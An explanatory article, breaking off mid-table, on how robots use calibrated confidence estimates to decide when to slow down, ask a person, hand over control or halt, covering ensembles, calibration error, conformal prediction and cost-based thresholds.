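# How a robot's confidence sets the level of human intervention: slowing, asking, handing over and halting

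## What it means to match human intervention to a robot's confidence

Robots that work without constant supervision sometimes meet situations they cannot handle, so their designers must decide when a person should step in. One approach bases that decision on the robot's confidence, a numerical estimate of how likely its next action or plan is to be right. The robot works alone while its confidence is high. As confidence falls, the robot acts more cautiously and people become more involved. Researchers have applied this approach to robot arms, surgical robots, planners built on language models and driverless taxis.

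A delivery robot reaches a dropped kerb and finds a parked scooter blocking half of it. Its software proposes a path through the remaining gap and gives that path a confidence score. At 0.97, the robot carries on at normal speed. At 0.85, it follows the same path more slowly, which gives its cameras time for a better view and shortens its stopping distance. At 0.6, it waits on the pavement, sends a remote operator a picture and asks whether the gap is wide enough. This is called remote assistance, because the operator answers but the robot still drives itself. At 0.35, the operator takes over and steers the robot around the scooter by video link. In a takeover like this, a person has full control for a time. Below 0.1, where the camera picture itself may be wrong and a remote driver would see no better, the robot halts until someone has dealt with the problem. These figures are invented,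 and a real design might merge some of the levels or add others.

Such a design is a graded response. It has several levels of intervention between carrying on and halting, and the robot's confidence determines which one applies. A threshold is a confidence value at which the response changes, and the robot at the kerb has four. The scheme depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. If the robot is 80% confident in each of a hundred paths but only fifty prove passable, all its thresholds are set at the wrong values.

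The levels are ordered by how much control the robot gives up, but human effort does not rise in the same order. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand. A simple pause demands the least, as when a driver stops an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers passes. Fine-grained manual control demands more, and temporarily changing the system's data or thresholds demands more still. Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from an emergency stop, because the machine can resume its task after an intervention.

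### Two errors and one threshold

A robot that decides when to involve people can go wrong in two ways. In a false stop, it halts, slows down or asks for help when it would have done well alone. In a missed intervention, it carries on when it needs help or should stop.

One example of a missed intervention is a Serve Robotics delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, the company's chief executive said that three internal sensors had failed at the same moment and that the glass was hard to see.

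False stops are harder to notice because nothing breaks. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) shows how one would arise. A robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack, controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers set a possible halting threshold at the 10th percentile of the model's confidence estimates. In one successful trial, confidence dropped below the threshold while the arm was grasping. In a trial where the placement failed, confidence dipped slightly below the threshold while the arm gripped the rounded glass, recovered as the arm approached the rack, and fell again when the arm began to set the bottle down. A rule that halted the robot at the first crossing would have prevented the failure but also interrupted the successful trial.

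Suppose the delivery robot meets 100 awkward kerbs, of which it could cross 90 alone and needs a person at 10. It has a single confidence threshold, so it either drives on or halts. The table gives invented outcomes for a threshold of 0.5 before the arrow and 0.9 after it.

| | Would have done well alone (90) | Needed a person (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries on | Correct: 85 → 60 | Missed intervention: 6 → 1 |
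| Robot halts | False stop: 5 → 30 | Justified stop: 4 → 9 |

Raising the threshold prevents five missed interventions and adds 25 false stops. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI models that predict a person's next action from video, describes this trade-off in terms of coverage and selective accuracy. Coverage is the share of all cases in which confidence reaches the threshold and the robot acts. Selective accuracy is the share of those cases in which the robot's action was right. In the table, coverage falls from 91% to 61%, while selective accuracy rises from 85 in 91 (about 93%) to 60 in 61 (about 98%). If accuracy didn't rise as coverage fell, the confidence estimate would be useless for setting the threshold, and a stricter threshold would only leave the robot idle more often. To reduce both errors at once, the designer needs a confidence estimate that better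 separates the ten hard kerbs from the ninety easy ones.

Intermediate levels are subject to the same limit, but they make the errors less disruptive. Many of the 30 false stops might become a few seconds of slow driving or a question that an operator can answer at a glance. Driving slowly also gives the robot a closer view of the gap, which may raise its confidence or lower it further. The designer can therefore have the robot respond to mild doubt, whereas an on/off rule would either ignore that doubt or leave stationary robots all over the pavement. However, the designer has more thresholds to set, and small interruptions can add up.

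*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) measures the reduction in human intervention. Its robot arm acts, asks a clarifying question, or requests that a person correct its movements manually through a control device. In a pick-and-place task with a cup, human intervention took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger, in which a watching person chooses when to step in, and 16% for EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot requests help when it is unsure of its low-level movements. Part of the gap may come from counting a question with no manual correction as a single step, which the paper justifies on the ground that answering is easier than steering. This may understate the effort for an operator who has to put down other work and study the scene before answering.

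### Who decides that help is needed

Researchers call an intervention robot-gated when the robot requests it, as at the kerb. In a human-gated intervention, a person watches the robot and decides when to take control and when to give it back. Both terms are standard in interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying human demonstrations and periodically hands control to a supervisor for corrections.

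With human gating, the supervisor's judgement does not depend on the robot's estimate of itself, so a person can catch an error that the robot makes with full confidence. But *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which introduced a robot-gated method, argues that human gating requires continuous monitoring and cannot scale to a few people supervising many robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) adds that people tire and cannot focus on many robots at once. A supervisor who looks at 20 robots in rotation for three seconds each leaves every robot unwatched for 57 seconds of each minute. A delivery robot moving at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in that time.

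Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform, has made this change in its commercial robot service. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one remote operator in Seoul could at first oversee two or three robots and can now oversee more than 20. Operators used to have to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs intervention. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The 99.2% is a share of distance, so of the more than 7,000 kilometres the robots travel each month, roughly 56 involve a person. Woowa Brothers, the operating company, supplied these figures, which measure how much help people gave. Lee does not specify what signal triggers a task, or how often a robot failed to call for help when it should have, which matters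 a great deal when nobody is watching continuously.

Robot gating therefore depends heavily on the robot's criterion for calling a person. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) notes that criteria set by hand may not match the moments when a person would step in, that uncertainty estimates for dangerous states can fluctuate during training, and that the settings need retuning for each task. The cup experiment is consistent with these criticisms, as the robot-gated EnsembleDAgger needed more human help than the human-gated HG-DAgger. The 2025 paper proposes training a function on people's decisions to intervene, so that the robot's requests follow human practice and become rarer as it improves. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) likewise cite an analysis in which simple confidence thresholds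 suffice only under restrictive conditions, and take it as a reason to learn the rule for deferring to a person.

A robot can call for human help at the right time and still crash. Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics machine also hit a bus shelter. GRASP Lab quotes a company vice president who blamed muted light and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter to avoid a post.

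### Uncertainty and risk

Uncertainty is how poorly the robot can predict whether its action will succeed, while risk is how bad an error would be, and either can be high when the other is low. A laundry-sorting robot may rate a sock as equally likely to be navy or black, but a wrong guess would only produce a mismatched pair. A robot carrying a pan of boiling oil past a child may have 99.9% confidence in its path, but an error could cause severe burns. A rule based on confidence alone would halt the first robot and let the second continue.

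*CATWAY* (2026), a decision method for robots that use a language model to interpret instructions, separates the robot's confidence from the consequences of its actions. The method uses the model's answers to assign a probability to each of four conditions: the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator supplies a table of losses, which sets how bad it would be to execute, ask or refuse under each condition, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Two operators can therefore make the same robot behave differently given the same probabilities. For example, a hospital ward would have good reason to set different losses from a warehouse with no people on the floor.

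Some of this literature uses "risk" to mean only the chance of failing a task. *ThriftyDAgger* requests help in novel states, where several trained networks disagree about what to do, and in risky states, where a learned estimate of the probability of failure is high. Ten people tested the method by supervising simulated peg-insertion robots while playing a memory-card game. Robots and people both performed better than under the next-best methods, and the people intervened less often. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the risk estimate covers task success and not physical harm. A robot can insert every peg and still injure the person beside it, so a design of this kind needs separate physical safeguards.

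Uncertainty also differs by source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, as when the delivery robot meets a type of street barrier missing from its training images. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, such as rain on the lens or an instruction to leave a parcel "by the door" of a house with two doors. More relevant training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

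The useful response depends on the source of the robot's doubt. If the robot meets a barrier that its training data didn't cover, a person who recognises the barrier can supply the missing information, and engineers can add the correction to the next round of training. If the robot doesn't know which door a customer means, it can ask. If rain is blurring its lens, it can look again or someone can wipe the lens. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that one confidence score can hide such differences. A robot may be unsure which object a phrase refers to, whether a skill will have its intended effect, or whether an update to its picture of the scene reflects a physical change. Ambiguous intent may call for clarification, doubt about an effect for observation, and an infeasible plan for a different skill. A robot can use a single score to choose how strongly to react, but not to work out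 what kind of help would resolve the doubt.

### From levels of automation to physical margin

The idea of degrees between manual and automatic control is much older than learning robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard reference. Related work on the same machines distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Designers still assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts. Intermediate levels attracted interest as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing. Parasuraman,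 Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then asked which functions to automate as well as how far, with the level set separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Research on adjustable autonomy let the level change during operation. One early prototype had five settings, from full autonomy through waypoint guidance and assisted remote driving to dormant, and the operator chose among them. Confidence-based designs base much of that choice on a number the robot computes.

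A more recent survey, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), argues that the response should also scale with the severity of the consequences and the remaining physical margin (roughly, the room and time left before the robot can no longer recover). Minor uncertainty may warrant another look or a lower speed, while the loss of a safety-critical sensor may require immediate fallback. At the kerb, a robot with a confidence of 0.6 has time to ask a question if there are two metres of empty pavement ahead, but not if its front wheels are in the road and a car is approaching. For the fastest hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, the survey assigns protection to automatic local mechanisms because people react too slowly.

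On this view, halting is not always the most cautious response. The survey notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A stop can also harm bystanders. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship delivery robots after a student in a wheelchair said one had trapped her at a kerb ramp, where the robots apparently waited to cross.

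Existing systems do not yet choose responses this finely. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, lists immature methods for triggering intervention under uncertainty among the field's persistent gaps, and names the calibrated selection of interventions as a research direction.

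## How a robot estimates its own confidence

A robot cannot know in advance whether an action will succeed, so its software has to estimate the likelihood from other signals. Five are common: disagreement among several networks, distance from the training data, the probabilities that a network assigns to its own outputs, agreement among repeated samples, and confidence stated in words. Each produces a raw score, which a designer must check against real outcomes before setting a threshold.

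Researchers often grade a confidence signal by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A signal that ranks every failure below every success has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

### Disagreement among several networks

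A robot can estimate its uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network receives the same camera image and instruction and proposes an action, and the robot uses the variance of the proposals as its measure of uncertainty. If five networks all propose moving a gripper about 10 centimetres, the training data was probably enough to determine the movement. Proposals ranging from 3 to 15 centimetres indicate that it was not.

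Disagreement of this kind mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out the standard decomposition for an action *a*, an observation *x* and network weights *θ*:

Var(*a* | *x*) = E_θ[Var(*a* | *x*, *θ*)] + Var_θ(E[*a* | *x*, *θ*])

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of each network's actions, averaged across the networks, E_θ[Var(*a* | *x*, *θ*)], and epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the networks' average actions, Var_θ(E[*a* | *x*, *θ*]).

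Ensembles miss errors that all their members share, and networks trained on the same data can produce the same wrong action. They also require a lot of computation, since engineers must train and run every member. Lee and Har approximate an ensemble by making small random changes to the weights of one trained network. Their robot acts on the original network's output and uses four altered copies only to measure disagreement. In 6,000 simulated runs under changed conditions, this method had the highest average AUROC of the five methods compared, but its performance varied widely. It reached 0.96 on one set of tasks with moved objects and 0.64 on another.

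In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Thompson, Koe and colleagues tested a five-network ensemble on a physical da Vinci surgical research robot. The robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape, though its networks had trained only on a simulated box. When the ensemble signalled a likely failure, a person took over by remote control.

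The raw variance hardly distinguished successful trials from failed ones. The change in variance after the first movement distinguished them much better, because disagreement tended to fall further in trials that went on to succeed. The researchers used 30 trials to set thresholds on this change and then ran 40 more, 21 of which needed a person. With a threshold on disagreement about position, the robot missed 2 of the 21 interventions and made 4 false stops in the other 19 trials. When disagreement about either position or rotation could trigger a request, missed interventions fell to 1 but false stops rose to 9.

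With the position threshold, 95% of trials reached the target shape, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. The 95% includes trials that the surgeon finished, so it measures how well the robot and surgeon performed together. The same thresholds were also tested on a two-armed version of the task, where only one of 10 trials needed help. The position threshold triggered 7 requests, while the rotation threshold triggered a request only in the trial that needed it.

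### Distance from the training data

A robot can also compare its current situation with its training examples. Its network converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar observations. The further a new embedding lies from those of the training examples, the less the training data covers the situation.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, add small uncertainty estimators, called heads, to a finished model without retraining it. For a new embedding *z* and stored embeddings *Z*, a head computes

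*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*)(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*k*(*Z*, *z*)

The function *k* measures the similarity between two embeddings, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as the distance between them grows. *K* contains the similarities among the stored embeddings, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small constant. With one stored example and a negligible *λ*, the formula reduces to 1 − *k*², so a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

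The researchers compared two such heads with ensembles of two policies (networks that choose a robot's actions) on ten simulated household tasks. One head's average uncertainty on a task had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the failure rate on that task, compared with 0.75 for the best ensemble score. That head scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of GPU time, while the ensemble with the best score took 38.8 minutes.

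They also tested referral, in which the robot passes its most uncertain cases to a stronger policy that stands in for a human helper. On a scale where random selection scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, the two heads scored 0.50 and 0.51 and the best ensemble 0.48. Counting the training demonstrations for each task scored 0.52. Most of the measured skill therefore came from identifying tasks with little or no training data. When choosing among starting positions within the same task, the best head scored only 0.11. Chance made this comparison hard, since the robot often succeeded from a given position on one run and failed from it on the next.

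The heads did better within tasks when the researchers deliberately disturbed the robot's inputs, scoring 0.46 and 0.40, while the ensemble scored 0.40. But some unfamiliar inputs were harmless. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of a head that used wrist-camera images without reducing the robot's success. Help from the stronger policy was not always useful either. When an obstruction hid most of the target object, that policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the robot.

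A distance measure also depends on the quality of the embeddings. If the network maps a familiar scene and a strange one to nearly the same numbers, the distance between them will be close to zero. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 centimetres, a head that took the whole context as input detected the shift no better than chance, while a head that took only the robot's own state detected every case. They propose using separate heads for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's state to identify what kind of help to request, such as a check of the wrist camera or a rewording of the instruction, but they did not test this.

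### Output probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence

Some vision-language-action models express movements as tokens, the discrete units in which language models produce text. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides each of seven dimensions of movement into small ranges and gives every range a probability. The robot can use the probability of the selected token as its confidence, or it can compute the entropy of the whole distribution:

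*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability. Four options with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while four equally likely options have 2 bits.

Token probabilities need almost no extra computation, but they measure confidence in the next movement, not in the outcome of the task. A robot that has just missed a cup may still assign high probability to moving its gripper towards the shelf. In *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026), which tested OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.45, no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

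Godwin then trained the model on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by how much of each attempt had elapsed. The training penalised the model unless its confidence in the successful attempt was at least 0.2 higher than in the failed one. AUROC rose to 0.74, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple classifier that read the original model's internal representations reached an AUROC of 0.64 and left the robot's actions unchanged. The test was too small to show which approach detects failures better, and a designer may reasonably prefer the classifier because it does not lower the success rate.

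Many newer models generate continuous movements and have no action-token probabilities. Designers can instead run such a model several times with different random noise and measure how much its outputs vary. Lee and Har point out that this mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, because the network's weights stay the same. The outputs may vary only because the robot can pass an obstacle safely on either side. They may also be similar but wrong, since one network can repeat the same mistake in every run.

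The same idea works for text. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* asked a vision-language model five times what a person in a kitchen video would do next. If four of the five runs answered "close fridge", that answer had a confidence of 0.8. *GroundControl* (2026), a study of navigation failures, includes a related measure that compares consecutive plans within one journey. It divides the content that two plans share by their combined content, averages the result over the journey, and subtracts that average from 1. A high value means the robot keeps changing its plan.

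A designer can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when the developer hides the model's internal probabilities. However, the model generates this number like any other text, so it need not match the model's success rate. The method also suits robot controllers poorly because, according to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, current vision-language-action models cannot reliably answer questions about their own actions.

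### Calibration error and how to reduce it

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort attempts into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts:

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
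|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, so stated confidence differs from the success rate by 15 percentage points on average.

To be useful for deciding when to intervene, a confidence score must separate likely successes from likely failures, and a low calibration error does not guarantee this. If the robot stated 0.6 for all ten attempts, its calibration error would be zero, because six succeeded, but no threshold could separate the six successes from the four failures. If it instead stated 0.99 for every success and 0.95 for every failure, its calibration error would be about 0.39, yet a threshold of 0.97 would separate the two groups. Designers therefore need to check both calibration and separation. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*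 (2026) found that one model, Qwen, was consistently more confident when its predictions were correct, but cautions that this does not show the model is calibrated.

The kitchen-video study shows that agreement between a model's runs can be misleading. On one dataset, the answer most runs agreed on was right for only 16% of clips, and the calibration error was 0.60. With so few correct answers, most of that error must be overconfidence, so the model must often have repeated the same wrong answer. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence did not reduce the error, which was 0.62.

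Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident or underconfident probabilities after training. A network first computes a raw score *zᵢ*, called a logit, for each option. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Engineers replace it with the value that best fits held-out examples with known answers. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the leading option has a probability of 0.87 at *T* = 1 and 0.67 at *T* = 2. The same option still leads, so the correction changes the robot's confidence without changing its action.

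Platt scaling works similarly but passes the confidence score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. If the curve rises, it keeps attempts in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change. Platt scaling could not have improved the chance-level ranking that Godwin found.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* measured calibration in 22 combinations of model and simulated task set, with 500 trials for each. For each trial, it averaged the probabilities of the tokens selected before the robot's first movement and compared that average with the outcome. Calibration error ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct on object-handling tasks to 0.381 for OpenVLA on the long tasks that Godwin also used.

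A model can succeed often and still be poorly calibrated. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of 500 trials on one task set but had a calibration error of 0.162. Because it failed only 14 times, overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of this error, and the rest must be underconfidence. A robot that relied on these scores would often stop unnecessarily.

In the OpenVLA tests that tracked confidence through a task, calibration improved until about the halfway point, then levelled off or worsened. Early movements gave the model a better view of the scene. Near the end, its confidence in its next movement could stay high even when the task could no longer succeed. A score taken mid-task may therefore be a better basis for intervention than one taken at the start, if the robot can safely wait that long.

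In one wine-bottle trial, confidence fell below the halting threshold during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. The researchers had set the threshold at the 10th percentile for each stage of the task, so about one trial in ten falls below it at every stage, regardless of how many will fail. To limit early false stops, they proposed halting only if the gripper was also touching an object or within a few inches of one. In two other trials, confidence started below the threshold while the gripper was still clear of the bottle. In one, confidence recovered and the robot succeeded. In the other, confidence fell again before the robot knocked the bottle over, and the proposed rule might have halted it before contact.

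The study also tested two corrections. One averaged the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The other applied Platt scaling separately to each dimension of movement, because calibration error differed between dimensions by up to a factor of two. In some cases, this lowered the error by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all dimensions. All these results come from simulation, mostly under conditions similar to the training data.

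### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build a range or set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If a delivery robot estimates the width of gaps on the pavement, for instance, its designers might want a range that contains the true width 90% of the time. The split version of the method keeps some examples out of training and uses them for calibration.

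1. Staff measure 20 gaps that the robot's training did not include.
2. For each gap, they record the difference between the robot's estimate and the true width. This difference is the nonconformity score. In centimetres, from smallest to largest, the scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 15.
3. They multiply 20 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18.9, and round up to 19. The 19th score is 11 centimetres.
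4. For each new gap, the robot adds and subtracts 11 centimetres from its estimate.

Suppose a robot 70 centimetres wide estimates the width of a gap, with a margin of 11 centimetres either way. An estimate of 85 centimetres gives a range of 74 to 96, so the robot can carry on, because it would fit even at the low end. An estimate of 78 gives a range of 67 to 89, which includes widths that are too narrow, so the robot might move closer for a better look or ask a person.

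The method works because, if all 21 cases come from the same conditions, a new error ranked with the 20 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. The chance that it falls in the first 19 is 19/21, or about 90.5%, and ties can only raise the coverage. This holds even when the robot's estimates are poor, although poor estimates produce wide ranges. When the robot chooses among separate options, such as plans or objects, the method produces a set of options instead of a range. KnowNo, a method for language-model planners, uses such sets to decide when to ask for help.

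The guarantee is an average over all cases. Coverage could be 95% on each of six dry days and 60% on a wet seventh day, and still average 90%. The guarantee also applies only to the quantity that the designers calibrated, so a correct range for the width of a gap does not guarantee that the robot will steer through it safely.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because new errors may no longer resemble the old ones. If snow doubled every error in the example, a margin of 11 centimetres would cover only the 13 cases whose original error was 5 centimetres or less. Coverage would fall to 65%, and the method would not detect the drop.

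Lee and Har tested calibrated thresholds under changes of this kind. They set each method's threshold using 50 successful simulated runs in familiar conditions, then moved objects or altered the scene. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a method flagged and the share of successes it let continue. On one set of tasks with moved objects, four of the five methods scored between 0.495 and 0.509, about what guessing would score. Their own method scored 0.61.

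### Updating the calibration during deployment

When conditions change, a robot can keep adjusting the range as new answers arrive. This is difficult because the robot learns the right action only when a person supplies it. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called ConformalDAgger.

The robot places a range around each action it proposes. When a person intervenes, the robot checks whether the person's action falls inside the range and updates the margin *q*:

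*q*_new = *q* + (*γ*/*p*)(*e* − *α*)

Here *e* is 1 if the person's action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The target error rate is *α*, *γ* sets the size of the adjustment, and *p* is the probability of receiving a human action at that moment. If *α* is 0.1, *γ* is 1 millimetre and a person always responds, each action outside the range widens the margin by 0.9 millimetres and each action inside narrows it by 0.1 millimetres. The margin therefore has no net change when one action in ten falls outside. If the robot receives a human action only a fifth of the time, it makes each adjustment five times larger to compensate for the missing ones. When nobody intervenes, the margin stays the same.

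The robot asks for help when its range is wider than a set threshold. A surprising correction can therefore make it ask more questions within the same task, before any retraining. With EnsembleDAgger, by contrast, corrections affect the uncertainty estimate only after engineers retrain the networks.

Zhao and colleagues tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated robot that had to place a cup where an expert wanted it. When the expert switched to a new location, the share of steps with human intervention rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger then learned the new location faster. In a physical test, a robot arm wiped a whiteboard while the expert changed from straight strokes to zigzags. With ConformalDAgger, the arm again asked for more help after the change, and after retraining it made clearer zigzags than with EnsembleDAgger.

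These gains appeared when the expert's preferences changed. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well.

In the long run, the range contains the person's action at the chosen rate, even if conditions keep changing. Real deployments are finite, however, so a robot may make many errors before the average settles. The method also needs corrections that the robot did not request. Without them, a robot with a narrow range would have no evidence that it had become overconfident. In these experiments, human input arrived at random on about 20% of steps. Coverage also treats the person's action as the right answer, so it offers no protection when the person is mistaken.

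### Why confidence alone is an incomplete trigger

A trigger based only on uncertainty would let the robot with the boiling oil continue past the child. One based only on predicted risk could fail in an unfamiliar situation, where the network may predict a low risk without any relevant evidence.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) combines the two estimates for robots that learn by trial and error. Before each action, a safety critic network predicts the risk of a future safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. It outputs four numbers in one pass. One is the predicted risk, and the other three, *ν*, *α* and *β*, give the uncertainty as *β*/(*ν*(*α* − 1)), where *ν* acts like the amount of supporting evidence. (This *α* is unrelated to the error rate in conformal prediction.) With *α* = 3 and *β* = 2, raising *ν* from 1 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.1.

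If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, the robot switches to a separate recovery policy, which engineers trained on human demonstrations of how to back away from trouble. The intervention is therefore automatic, although the same rule could call a person. The researchers counted unsafe events during training and measured the success rate of the final policy:

| Task | Unsafe events: risk only → combined | Success: risk only → combined |
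|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 234 → 154 | 77% → 81% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 360 → 310 | 63% → 67% |
| Inserting a USB connector (physical robot) | 32 → 15 | 66% → 83% |

Across the three tasks, the combined trigger produced 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone was the weaker trigger, but it added useful information to the risk estimate. Success rates were also better with the combined trigger, which suggests that it did not reduce unsafe events just by making the robot too cautious to learn.

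Shithil and Liu also compared their critic's uncertainty estimates with an ensemble's on the USB task. The ensemble ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its calibration error was 0.38. SEVI had an AUROC of 0.92 and a calibration error of 0.07. A designer who checked only the ensemble's AUROC might have trusted its probabilities far too much.

Even with the combined trigger, 479 unsafe events still occurred across the three tasks, and the method gives no formal guarantee against them. Its warnings were weakest on the nut task under altered conditions, where the critic identified only 48% of the unsafe runs.

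## Setting the thresholds from the costs of errors

An error does far more harm when a robot is carrying boiling oil past a child than when it is sorting socks. Designers can build this difference into the thresholds by assigning a cost to each response in each condition the robot might face. The robot calculates each response's expected cost by multiplying its cost in each condition by the estimated probability of that condition and adding the results. It then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. The thresholds are the probabilities at which this choice changes.

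The costs can be in any unit, because only their relative sizes matter. Multiplying every cost by ten changes no decision.

### Chow's rule

An early version of this method comes from pattern recognition, where a machine either assigns an input to a class or rejects it, leaving it unclassified. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine has confidence *p* in its best answer, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which means when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*.

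*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, for which the machine answers only when its confidence is above 0.8. It answers whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimate can be rough as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 0.81 to 0.80 lets 100 more cases through, each has a confidence of about 0.8, so about 20 of the answers will be wrong. Adding up the errors from every such step gives the total without anyone having to look up the right answers. The calculation works only if the confidence is calibrated.

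### Three responses and two thresholds

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions adds a middle response that puts off the choice until more information arrives. A robot might carry on, ask a person or refuse. Let *π* be the probability that carrying on is safe. Carrying on costs *C*ₛ if it is safe and *C*ₕ if there is a hazard, and *A* and *R* are the corresponding costs of asking and refusing. Carrying on is cheaper than asking when

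*C*ₛ*π* + *C*ₕ(1 − *π*) < *A*ₛ*π* + *A*ₕ(1 − *π*)

Solving this for *π* gives the upper threshold, above which the robot carries on:

upper threshold = (*C*ₕ − *A*ₕ) / [(*C*ₕ − *A*ₕ) + (*A*ₛ − *C*ₛ)]

Comparing asking with refusing in the same way gives the lower threshold, below which the robot refuses:

lower threshold = (*A*ₕ − *R*ₕ) / [(*A*ₕ − *R*ₕ) + (*R*ₛ − *A*ₛ)]

In the upper threshold, *C*ₕ − *A*ₕ is the harm that asking avoids when there is a hazard, and *A*ₛ − *C*ₛ is the effort that asking wastes when there is none. If the harm avoided is nine times the effort wasted, the robot carries on only when its confidence is above 9/10. If the lower threshold is higher than the upper one, asking is never the best response, and the robot should switch directly between carrying on and refusing.

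Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, applied the theory to oil exploration, where a company can drill, investigate further or abandon the field. They gave each field its own costs and revenues. The thresholds for drilling and for further investigation were 0.40 and 0.17 in one field, and 0.65 and 0.62 in another. At a 45% chance of oil, the company would therefore drill in the first field but abandon the second.

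### An example with four responses

The same method works for any number of responses. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the probability *p* that the gap ahead contains a hazard, and its designers assign these invented costs:

| Response | Cost without a hazard | Cost with a hazard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 100*p* |
| Slow down | 1 | 30 | 1 + 29*p* |
| Ask | 3 | 5 | 3 + 2*p* |
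| Halt | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6*p* |

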